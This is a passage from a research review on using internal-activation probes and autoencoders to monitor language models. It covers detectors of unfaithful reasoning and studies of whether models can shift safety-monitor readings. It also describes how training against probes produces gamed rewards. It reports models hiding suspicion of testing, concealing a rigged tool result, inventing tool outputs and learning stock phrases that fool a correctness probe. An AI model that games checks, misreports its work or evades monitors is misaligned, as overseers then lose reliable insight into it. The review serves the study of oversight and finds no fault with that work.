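One possible source is circuit tracing, which approximates a model's computation as a graph. The nodes are features active in the model, roughly the concepts it represents, and the links estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, used it to build a detector called CIE-Scorer, which works as follows:

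1. In each sentence of the reasoning, select a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
2. Trace a circuit for those tokens and compress it into a list of numbers. The lists for all sentences form an "internal" graph.
3. Average the model's hidden states over each sentence. These averages form an "external" graph, which represents the written reasoning.
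4. Calculate the distance between the two graphs, and flag the reasoning as unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance is

d = min Σ [α(A₁(i,j) − A₂(k,l))² + (1 − α)‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖²] πᵢₖ πⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all sentences i and j in one graph and k and l in the other. X holds the numbers for each sentence, A holds the strength of the links between sentences, and π matches the sentences of one graph to those of the other. The minimum is over all possible matchings. The first term grows when the sentences relate to each other differently in the two graphs, the second grows when matched sentences differ, and α sets the balance.

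Both graphs come from the model's activations, so this is less of a comparison between computation and text than it sounds. Training also adjusts the distance between the graphs to be small for reasoning that people have labelled faithful and large for reasoning labelled unfaithful. CIE-Scorer is therefore a trained classifier with an unusual structure rather than a neutral measurement.

On reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B, CIE-Scorer classified 69% of cases correctly for logic questions, 78% for TruthfulQA, 77% for algebra and 78% for biomedical questions. These were the best results in the paper's comparison, but it appears to omit a strong competitor, a language-model judge that reads only the text and assesses the reasoning as a whole. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the labels, had already tested that judge and another text-only judge that looks for errors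 in individual steps. The judge scores in the CIE-Scorer paper match those of the step-by-step judge, which was usually the weaker of the two. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Step-by-step judge | Whole-reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 60.8 | 59.4 | 77.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 71.5 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Algebra | 72.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Biomedical | 79.7 | 69.2 | 79.2 |

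The whole-reasoning judge has a slightly higher average, 73.6 against 71.2. The two papers may not have used exactly the same cases, so we can't conclude that reading the text works better. But we don't yet have good evidence that the circuits reveal anything a careful reader would miss.

### Labels for something nobody can observe

FaithCoT-Bench may be unable to provide such evidence. Its labels should record whether the written reasoning matches the model's actual reasoning, but nobody can observe the actual reasoning. Two annotators instead looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or an argument that seemed built to justify an answer chosen in advance. They discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was high, but that shows only that they applied the guidelines in the same way. They would label reasoning faithful if it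 read well but misdescribed the computation, and a detector that caught the mismatch would be scored as wrong.

Unfaithful reasoning can still end in the right answer, which limits what correctness signals can detect. In the benchmark, this happened in 185 of the 389 cases that the annotators judged unfaithful, so even a perfect correctness probe would have missed nearly half of them.

Planting a hint gives better ground truth, because when a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very likely caused the switch. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) planted misleading hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and found 10,276 such switches across 12 reasoning models. The only remaining step is to check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

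Even faithfulness itself is hard to measure. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search classified 74.4% of them as faithful, and the same search backed by a panel of three language models classified 82.6% as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% as faithful.

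The gap was largest for sycophancy hints, which push the model to agree with someone's suggestion. The panel method rated 97% of these cases faithful, while Sonnet rated 54% faithful, and the two agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet.

The classifiers disagreed mostly about reasoning that mentions a hint without admitting to relying on it. For example, a model might write that a professor suggests B and that it will solve the problem independently, then choose B. Whether that counts as faithful depends partly on the definition, so a probe trained on such labels would reflect whichever definition the researcher chose.

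### Hidden states put into words

A probe answers one question, which a researcher has to choose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from the AI company Anthropic that doesn't need a question. It consists of two copies of the language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training reduces the average error

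E‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is the hidden state, V(h) the description and R(V(h)) the rebuilt version. In three Claude models, the rebuilt hidden states captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

Anthropic used the tool to look for beliefs a model doesn't put into words. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle will retire it and that Kyle is having an affair. In one run, the model decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but the verbalizer's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

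Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should make it more or less suspicious of being tested and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. They verbalized 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test.

They first compared tests with real use. The tool flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Next, they tried changing the model's hidden states directly. Adding a direction for test awareness raised the readings in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The readings fell or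 stayed the same, though several changes were small enough to be noise.

The second check is the most convincing because the other two compare different prompts. A verbalizer that only recognised test-like subject matter would pass those two regardless of what the model believed. The researchers acknowledge that none of the checks shows how strongly the model believed it was in a test.

They also tested whether a description captures something the model uses. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into hidden states and added the difference to the model's own hidden states. The model then gave odd numbers more often than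 it did after a random change. This is good evidence of a cause missing from the model's text, although the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

The verbalizer also often makes false claims about the prompt, which anyone can check against the text. Its broad themes are more reliable than its details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable than isolated ones. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats growing confabulation as a problem in other models and proposes a training method that limits it.

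Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal because the reconstructor needs a description that identifies the hidden state, and a false description can do that. For example, "the woman drinking champagne" may pick out the right guest at a party even if her glass contains ginger ale. Šekrst and Geld see this as another case of the unfaithful reasoning problem, in which people treat a text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process.

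Tests with known answers give mixed results. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations revealed the invention with phrases such as "mock license records", and only about 1% of honest transcripts caused a false alarm. But the scores varied too much between training runs to compare different versions of the autoencoder.

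In Bazzani and Mossing's other test, the tool had to detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which they determined by removing the hint. The tool's score stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and better designs didn't raise it. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) supports this suggestion. Three tools that read activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting which changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. When a change did affect behaviour, the verbalizer's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools did help investigators find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. So they seem better at showing what a model represents than at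 showing which of those representations produced the answer, and faithfulness depends on the latter.

### Which of the two misleads

When an internal signal and the model's text disagree, at least one of them is misleading, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The blackmail test has examples of both. In the run described above, the tool's output suggested a suspicion that the text left out. Over the whole test, however, the model mentioned its suspicion in the text more often than the tool detected it. The tool missed the suspicion even at tokens right next to the model's statement of it, so in those cases the signal was apparently at fault.

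Whether an overseer should believe the signal over the text depends partly on how often the reasoning is unfaithful. If 5% of a model's reasoning is unfaithful and the signal is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the text is faithful, then the text is misleading in only 32% of the cases where the two disagree. When the signal's error rate is the same for faithful and unfaithful text, an overseer should trust the signal in a disagreement only if it errs less often than the reasoning is unfaithful.

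An overseer needs a third source of evidence to decide an individual case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had one when Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on that result. Circuit tracing, which doesn't use the verbalizer, also showed the earlier calculation outweighing the tool's result, so the text was misleading in this case.

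## Can a model change its internal signals at will?

If a model can shift its own monitored signals while it runs, it could give a wrong answer without the monitor flagging it, even if the monitor's verdicts were kept out of training. Researchers can shift such signals from outside the model, as Lee and colleagues did when they made the CountDown model declare success on a wrong answer.

### Learning to move a score

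Neuroscientists study this kind of control in people with neurofeedback, in which subjects see a score computed from their own brain activity and try to change it. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, describe a typical experiment:

1. A circle appears on a screen, sometimes next to a picture such as a face, and the experimenter asks the subject to make the circle as large as possible.
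2. A scanner records the subject's brain activity.
3. A classifier turns the recording into a score, such as how closely it resembles the activity that a face the subject likes would produce.
4. The score sets the size of the circle.
5. The subject tries different mental strategies over many trials, without knowing what the score measures.

People can learn to do this, and some have learned to control a single neuron. Human experiments usually last hours or days, long enough for connections in the brain to change. The experiments on language models instead leave the weights fixed, so a model can learn only from the conversation. The model's hidden states take the place of brain activity, the classifier is usually a probe, and its result appears as text in the conversation.

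### The first report of control

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, May 2025) reported that models could control their activations. For each of a set of sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, the researchers measured the model's hidden states along a chosen direction and converted the result to a label of 0 or 1. The model saw up to 256 labelled sentences and then had to produce activations that matched a given label. In one version, it did this while writing a new sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could not choose words to fit the label.

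When the models wrote their own sentences, their activations moved as requested, most strongly along the direction of a morality probe. The effects were generally larger in bigger models and deeper layers. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effects were much smaller.

The control was also imprecise. When a direction accounted for a large share of the variation in a model's activations, examples labelled by that direction usually shifted the activations along it less than examples labelled by other directions did.

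### Control or a choice of words

A model can succeed at the writing task without access to its hidden states. If the sentences labelled 1 are about kindness, it can write another sentence about kindness, and the words themselves will raise the probe's reading. Supplying the sentence doesn't fully solve this problem. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the model may still have been preparing to write something kind when the researchers replaced its words.

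In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested a related task from Ji-An and colleagues, in which the model predicts the label of a new sentence. Classifiers given only the input, before any layer had processed it, did at least as well as the models. The researchers also created labels from a probe trained on shuffled data, which removed the link to the sentences' meaning. With these labels, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. Singh and colleagues conclude that the results on controlling internal signals could also come from a model's ordinary ability to control what it writes.

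The dispute is about privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders lack. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, whereas other people have to infer it. Aoki and colleagues say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can access that quantity through its internal states but an observer who sees only its input and output text can't reliably work it out.

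In September 2026, they published an experiment that required such access. They told four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without telling them what it measured. The score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth. It rose with the probe's reading under one rule, fell as the reading rose under another, and was random under a third. A model that could control its activations would raise the reading under the first rule and lower it under the second. But the sentiment reading in the middle layer rose under all three rules, so most of the change was unrelated to the feedback.

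Aoki and colleagues also asked the models to classify each sentence themselves, which gave 120 comparisons in all. The two opposite rules produced a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of them, 24 of which involved sentiment. Results varied between models, with 19 of 30 comparisons significant for Qwen3-8B and 6 of 30 for Qwen3-32B. All the effects were small, with a standardised difference below 0.5, which for the probe readings corresponds to an AUROC of at most about 0.64.

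Chance alone would produce about six significant results out of 120 at the usual 5% level, so something probably did move the readings, though it may not have been the model's control over them. High scores work as praise, and praise might make a model's representation of a neutral sentence more positive. Because a positive reading gets a high score under the first rule and a low one under the second, this reaction alone would create a difference in the expected direction. Conversely, Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that a model that fails this test may still be able to control its internal signals.

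### A second model as the writer

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, published a larger test in October 2026. They distinguish three reasons why a model's score might move as requested:

- The model learns from the conversation which sentences get high or low scores.
- The model uses access to its own activations to choose sentences.
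- The model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

Only the last two count as control. To separate a model's writing skill from its access to its own activations, the researchers had one model write the sentences and computed the score from the activations of a subject model as it read them. The writer saw the scores. Each of five models wrote sentences for every model to read, including itself. If that access helps, a model should be able to move its own score more than an equally skilled outside writer can.

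The researchers estimated the expected movement as

m + a + b,

where m is the average over all pairs of different models, a is the writer's skill and b is how easily the subject's scores move under any writer. They fitted these numbers to the 20 pairs of different models and then checked whether the five models writing for themselves did better than predicted.

The researchers used 42 scores. Six came from probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness. The other 36 had no obvious link to the text, such as how sharply the hidden state changes direction from one token to the next. They scaled each score so that 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences.

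Scores also drift for other reasons, for instance because the conversation grows longer. For every real session, the researchers therefore ran at least one control session with the same instructions but random scores. They subtracted the control result from the real one and compared sessions that asked for a high score with sessions that asked for a low one:

control = (real − random, when asked to raise) − (real − random, when asked to lower).

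Suppose that when the model tries to raise a score, the score rises by 5 points in real sessions and 4 in random ones. When the model tries to lower it, the score rises by 3 points in real sessions and 4 in random ones. The measured control is (5 − 4) − (3 − 4) = 2 points. Without the random sessions, the 5-point rise might look like control, although 4 points of it occur even when the model sees random scores. Subtracting the difference for lowering is necessary because real scores are more consistent from turn to turn than random ones, and that consistency could itself move the activations.

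In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a fixed sentence as the model's reply at every turn, so the model could only change how it processed the sentence. In the table, the free-writing column gives the signal's movement in the requested direction after 20 turns, and the fixed-sentence column gives the gap between raising and lowering the signal after 30 turns.

| Model | Free writing, own score | Fixed sentence |
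|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 24 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not tested | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, OLMo-3.1-32B | within 1 of zero | within 0.2 of zero |
| Four other models | not tested | within 0.2 of zero |

Gemma and Qwen3.5 also moved other models' scores by amounts similar to the 24 points, and no model had a significant advantage on its own activations. When Mistral or OLMo wrote the sentences, Gemma's and Qwen3.5's scores did not change. If Gemma and Qwen3.5 had been changing how they processed the sentences, their scores should have moved regardless of which model wrote them. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from learning which sentences score well, even though the researchers had designed most of the scores to be hard to guess from the text.

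The fixed-sentence effects are better evidence of control, and they are statistically significant for three of the ten models. They are also tiny, since an effect of 1.8 points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation if scores follow a bell curve. Telling the Qwen models how the researchers computed the score made no difference.

### Six safety monitors

Baldelli and colleagues then repeated the fixed-sentence test with monitors for falsehood, deception, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. They trained each monitor on one dataset and tested it on another. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 and was lowest for deception. Eight models had to try to raise or lower the monitors' readings while repeating sentences that the monitors flagged.

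Averaged over the monitors, no model learned to lower the reading. Qwen3.5-27B's readings were about one point higher when it was told to raise them than when it was told to lower them, but only when it didn't know what the score measured. Its readings rose relative to the control sessions under both instructions. Three other models' readings moved slightly the wrong way, mostly when the models knew what the monitor detected.

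Letting the models reason before each sentence did not help. The results became noisier, and no model kept a positive average effect across turns. Qwen3.5-27B showed a lasting effect on the truthfulness monitor alone when it didn't know what the score measured, but one such result is weak evidence with so many combinations of model and monitor.

The monitors' readings drifted by tens of points during a session, whether the feedback was real or random. This drift is currently a bigger problem than deliberate control for an overseer who uses a fixed threshold. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a stronger shift. When researchers replayed role-play conversations to a Gemma model, its representation of which answers were factual reversed for questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general ones.

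### Raising and lowering a signal

Models do better when they are told which concept to represent. Lindsey found that Claude models represented a concept more strongly when asked to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence than when asked not to. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models and found that most could easily strengthen their representation of a harmless concept such as bread. When asked not to think about the concept, most only brought it back to about its level when it isn't mentioned.

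Four kinds of activation monitor usually didn't detect the concept in that second case. But the sentence wasn't about bread, so the monitors may have been right. Hiding a deception while carrying it out would be a different task. A reader commenting on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a post about the same work, suggested that the model may store an instruction to avoid bread in a form that the monitors don't read, and the researchers agreed that this was possible.

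It is unclear whether stronger models have more control. Ji-An and colleagues found larger effects in larger models, but Kowalski and colleagues found no link with size, and newer models in most families seemed to have less control. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller and older models, scored highest. The October neurofeedback study tested ten open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, so it can't rule out stronger control in the largest models.

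### Control without a visible score

In neurofeedback, the researchers show the model its score at every turn, which an overseer would have no reason to do. Without the score, a model would need another way to tell whether it had changed its signals as intended, and that information could come from privileged access to its own internal states.

The evidence for such access is mixed. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) found that models could often predict how strongly their hidden states represented two competing answers. Singh and colleagues matched or beat those predictions with classifiers given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome". In *Would this change your answer?*, two models learned to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and neither had an advantage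 in predicting itself.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies (how they tend to respond). In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an observer built from a model's own weights answered questions about the model's behaviour better than outside models trained on the same data. The paper concludes that privileged access "likely contributes" to this advantage, but leaves open whether the observer can report internal states that don't show in the output. For correctness, Ashuach and colleagues found only a small advantage, and only on factual questions.

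### Would a self-verification signal be easier to move?

None of these experiments used a probe for whether the model's own current answer is correct. The truthfulness monitor comes closest, but the researchers applied it to statements they chose. Ji-An and colleagues suggested extending neurofeedback to confidence and error monitoring. A suitable test would keep a model's own wrong answer fixed and check whether the model could raise the probe's estimate that the answer is correct, compared with sessions that showed random scores.

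The failure to lower the safety monitors' readings may offer little reassurance about self-verification monitors. Safety monitors raise an alarm when a reading is high, so a model has to lower it to escape detection. To escape a self-verification monitor, a model would have to raise the estimated chance that its answer is correct, and raising readings has been easier so far. But correctness may not behave like a concept that is either present or absent. The CountDown model has separate "success" and "failure" units, so to pass off a wrong answer as correct, it might also have to suppress the "failure" signal.

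Changing this signal could also make the model perform worse. In Kowalski and colleagues' tests, thinking about an unrelated concept did not reduce one model's accuracy on algebra problems, but the algebra didn't depend on that concept. The CountDown model uses its verdict to decide whether to keep searching, so if it raised that signal on a wrong attempt, it might stop and submit the wrong answer. A model could change a copy of the verdict that plays no part in its decision, like some of those Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma, without that risk. An overseer would therefore have reason to read the verdict where the model itself relies on it.

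## What happens to the signal when training rewards it?

A model that can't change its internal signals during a conversation may still end up with misleading ones, because training changes the weights that produce them. The risk is greatest when the training reward depends on the signal. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In 1902, the government in Hanoi tried to get rid of rats by paying for rat tails, so people began to farm rats (Baker, Huizinga et al., *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025).

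A probe is accurate on outputs like those in its training data. Rewarding a high probe score leads the model to produce different outputs, and the probe may not be accurate on those. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to arithmetic problems, half of them right. Of the 500 right ones, 450 have a neat layout, and of the 500 wrong ones, only 50 do. A probe that detects only neatness then has an AUROC of 0.9. If training rewards a high probe score, the model can learn to write every solution neatly without getting better at arithmetic. Half the solutions are still wrong, but they all get the same high score, so the AUROC falls to 0.5.

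### A student experiment on CountDown

The collapsed CountDown model described earlier comes from Yeung and Ramaswamy's June 2026 student project report for a Stanford course, which is the most direct test of a correctness probe as a reward. They started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned the puzzle from worked examples. They first trained it for 100 steps on an ordinary reward that gave 1 point for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Its success rate on 50 test problems rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

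This training also made the signal better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.912 before training and 0.982 after. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AUROC after training was 0.974. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that the same kind of training makes models severely overconfident. Both results can be true because a model can put too much probability on its answers even when its hidden states separate right from wrong better than before.

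The probe was very useful when it only selected answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy had the model write 16 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest probe score, which raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When they accepted only the top-scoring half of the answers, 98% were right. Selection raised the larger model's accuracy by 8.6 points, compared with 12.1 for the smaller model.

They then used the probe's estimate as the whole reward in two runs, one starting from the trained model and the other from the model before that training. The table compares the probe's average estimate with the average score from the answer-checking program, which had no influence on these runs.

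| Training step | Trained start: probe | Trained start: checker | Untrained start: probe | Untrained start: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

By the end of both runs, the probe rated the answers as almost certain to be correct, although their accuracy had fallen. The headline loss of 25 points for the first run is the drop in the checker's score during training. On held-out problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell by 31 points in the first run, from 55.0% to 23.6%, and by 22 points in the second, from 29.0% to 7.3%.

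The model had learned to write in a style that was correlated with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "step by step" and "therefore". After ordinary training, 15% of solutions contained at least three kinds. After the second probe-rewarded run, all of them did, and the correlation between these phrases and correctness had dropped from 0.32 to 0.03. In one solution, the target was 25, but the model gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84. A correlation of 0.32 is too weak to explain the probe's AUROC of 0.982, so the probe must have used other features as well, and training must have changed those too.

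Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour. Before the probe-rewarded training, adding this direction to the hidden states changed accuracy about as much as adding a random direction. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) similarly reports that probes worked well from early in training, but steering along their directions had no effect in 43 of 48 conditions.

After the first probe-rewarded run, adding the probe's direction gave 8.3 points higher accuracy than adding a random one. An unrewarded direction that also predicted correctness gave no such advantage. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training had given the rewarded direction some causal influence. The evidence is weak, because accuracy was 25.3% with the rewarded direction and 23.7% with no steering, so most of the gap arose because the random direction lowered accuracy. At twice the strength,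 the rewarded direction did worse than the random one.

The collapse is too large to dismiss as noise. Still, this is student work on one puzzle with one training algorithm, and Yeung and Ramaswamy did not repeat the reward experiment on the larger model because of its cost. The experiment shows that a nearly perfect probe can fail badly as a reward, but not how often the same failure would occur with larger models.

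### Designs that put less pressure on the probe

Yeung and Ramaswamy also looked for ways to use the probe in training without making it the target. Their algorithm has the model write a group of G solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σ rⱼ,

where rᵢ is the reward of solution i and the sum runs over the other solutions. Training makes a solution more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the most cautious design, the checker still supplies rᵢ, but the probe's estimates for the other solutions replace their rewards in the average. This average doesn't depend on solution i, so a solution can't improve its own standing by pleasing the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy argued for this design on theoretical grounds and did not run it.

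Two other training runs used the probe and did not collapse. In one, the reward was the checker's score multiplied by the probe's estimate, so a wrong answer could never receive more than 0.1. The accuracy of the first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. In the other, the model wrote eight solutions and learned only from the four that the probe rated highest, with the checker still setting the reward. Accuracy was 59.8%, and the average number of answers per solution fell from 1.83 to 0.91, so some solutions contained no answer. Neither gain in accuracy was significant when the researchers counted one solution per problem.

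Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest that such designs matter most for tasks that no program can check. But all three need a checker to compute the reward, so a developer without one can't use them without changes. The multiplied reward also still partly rewards the model for raising the probe's score, because a correct answer with a probe score of 0.99 gets a higher reward than one with a score of 0.6.

### Rewarding confidence without a probe

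Some methods reward a model's own confidence, with no answer key. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes Intuitor, a 2025 method whose only reward is "self-certainty". A response gets a higher reward when the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens. This works as long as confident answers tend to be right, but if the model is overconfident, training may reinforce its errors.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests a related reward, in which the model answers a question several times and its most common answer counts as correct. Performance improved at first and then fell quickly. Before the fall, a shrinking share of these majority answers was right, so the model was learning from increasingly inaccurate labels. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong majority answers, which is good evidence that those answers caused the collapse.

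*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds the same rise and fall in every method it tests whose reward comes from the model itself. These rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences. As a simplified example, suppose each round of training squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, those shares become 69% and 31% after one round, then 84% and 16% after two. This helps if the first answer is right and hurts if it is wrong. However, training that reinforced a wrong answer to one problem could still correct the answer to another.

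A probe starts with an advantage over raw confidence because it is fitted to answers known to be right or wrong. In the CountDown run that started from the trained model, this may have kept the probe's estimate close to the checker's score for about 30 steps. But the labels described the old outputs, and nothing in the reward corrected the probe once the outputs had changed.

### What training can change

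A model can raise a probe's score by writing different text or by computing different hidden states for the same text. If s is the probe's score for an output y, and π(y) is the model's probability of writing y, the change in weights that raises the average score fastest is

∇E[s] = E[s ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s].

The first term makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The second changes the score of a given output by changing its hidden states. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without the second term. A developer can drop the second term by treating the score as a plain number, as most reinforcement learning does with any reward. The hidden states may still drift, because the same weights produce both them and the text. If the developer instead reads the score from a frozen copy of the original model,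 only the text can affect it.

This explains an apparent conflict over "frozen" probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* froze the probe but applied it to the changing model, and kept the second term. The penalty fell to zero, but the model's harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fel and colleagues instead froze the model that the probe read. In the same harmfulness setting, their method produced less harmful output than training against continuously updated probes, at the same level of usefulness, and kept the trained model easier to monitor.

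In the first of these studies, updating the probes raised one model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Freshly trained probes still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, close to the values before training.

But a probe penalty specifies only what a model should avoid. The models trained against harmfulness probes almost never refused a harmful request outright. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish, and many other responses were broken text.

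Fel and colleagues describe three ways a probe can stop detecting a property. The property can move to a different direction in the hidden states, disappear from a layer, or remain there in a form that no linear probe can read. To illustrate the third, suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. Harmful outputs give (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for harmful outputs and −1 for harmless ones.

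Fel and colleagues wanted a bird-photo classifier to ignore the background, so they repeatedly removed the difference between its average hidden states for land and water backgrounds at one layer. At that layer, the original probe's AUROC for the background fell to 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later.

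They therefore propose testing a monitor at five levels after training:

1. Reuse the original probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear probe at that layer.
4. Read a different layer.
5. Use a different model to judge the input or output.

After a language model was trained not to give in to users' false corrections, the original direction's AUROC for this behaviour fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe had a perfect AUROC. In the reward-hacking experiments, letting training act through the second term made the original probe perform much worse, even though hacking had stopped. Refitting the probe restored its performance, but an overseer who kept using the original would not have known that it had degraded.

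Refitting the probe requires new labelled examples, which may be hard to get for the behaviour the overseer fears. The overseer must also suspect that the probe has failed. Baldelli and colleagues note that fine-tuning can teach models to evade activation monitors, and a failed probe may raise no alert.

How the score is used in training also matters. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had a small model write five responses to each prompt, then trained it to prefer the response a probe scored as least toxic over the one scored as most toxic. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, or to 11% when a text classifier replaced the probe. Probes that were not used in training still had an AUROC of 0.938 after the probe-based training and 0.866 after the classifier-based training. So training on a probe's scores doesn't necessarily harm other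 probes more than training on a text classifier's scores does, although each result comes from a single noisy run.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. (They work at Goodfire, as do Fel and colleagues, and the company has an interest in showing that developers can train on internal signals.) Their system works as follows:

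1. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and estimates which are false.
2. The model looks at each suspect claim again and chooses to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Another probe, reading the frozen original model, scores the retraction or correction.
4. That score, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, is the reward.

The whole system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of that came from the monitoring system rather than from what the model learned. The trained model making fewer false claims by itself accounted for only 10 points. Inserting the corrections into the text made the model more careful in what followed, which accounted for another 35, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. Using probes to compute the reward for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

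Prasad and colleagues checked for some obvious ways to game the reward. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per response. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they read the original model or the trained one. The researchers conclude that learning to correct claims was easier for the model than fooling the probe, but acknowledge that longer training might change this.

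A frozen copy blocks only one of the two routes. The stock phrases in the CountDown experiment were in the text, so a frozen model reading them would probably have scored them highly too. The two experiments may differ mainly in what was easiest to learn. Retracting a doubtful claim is easy, but solving an arithmetic puzzle is harder than writing "step by step".

### Penalties for reward hacking

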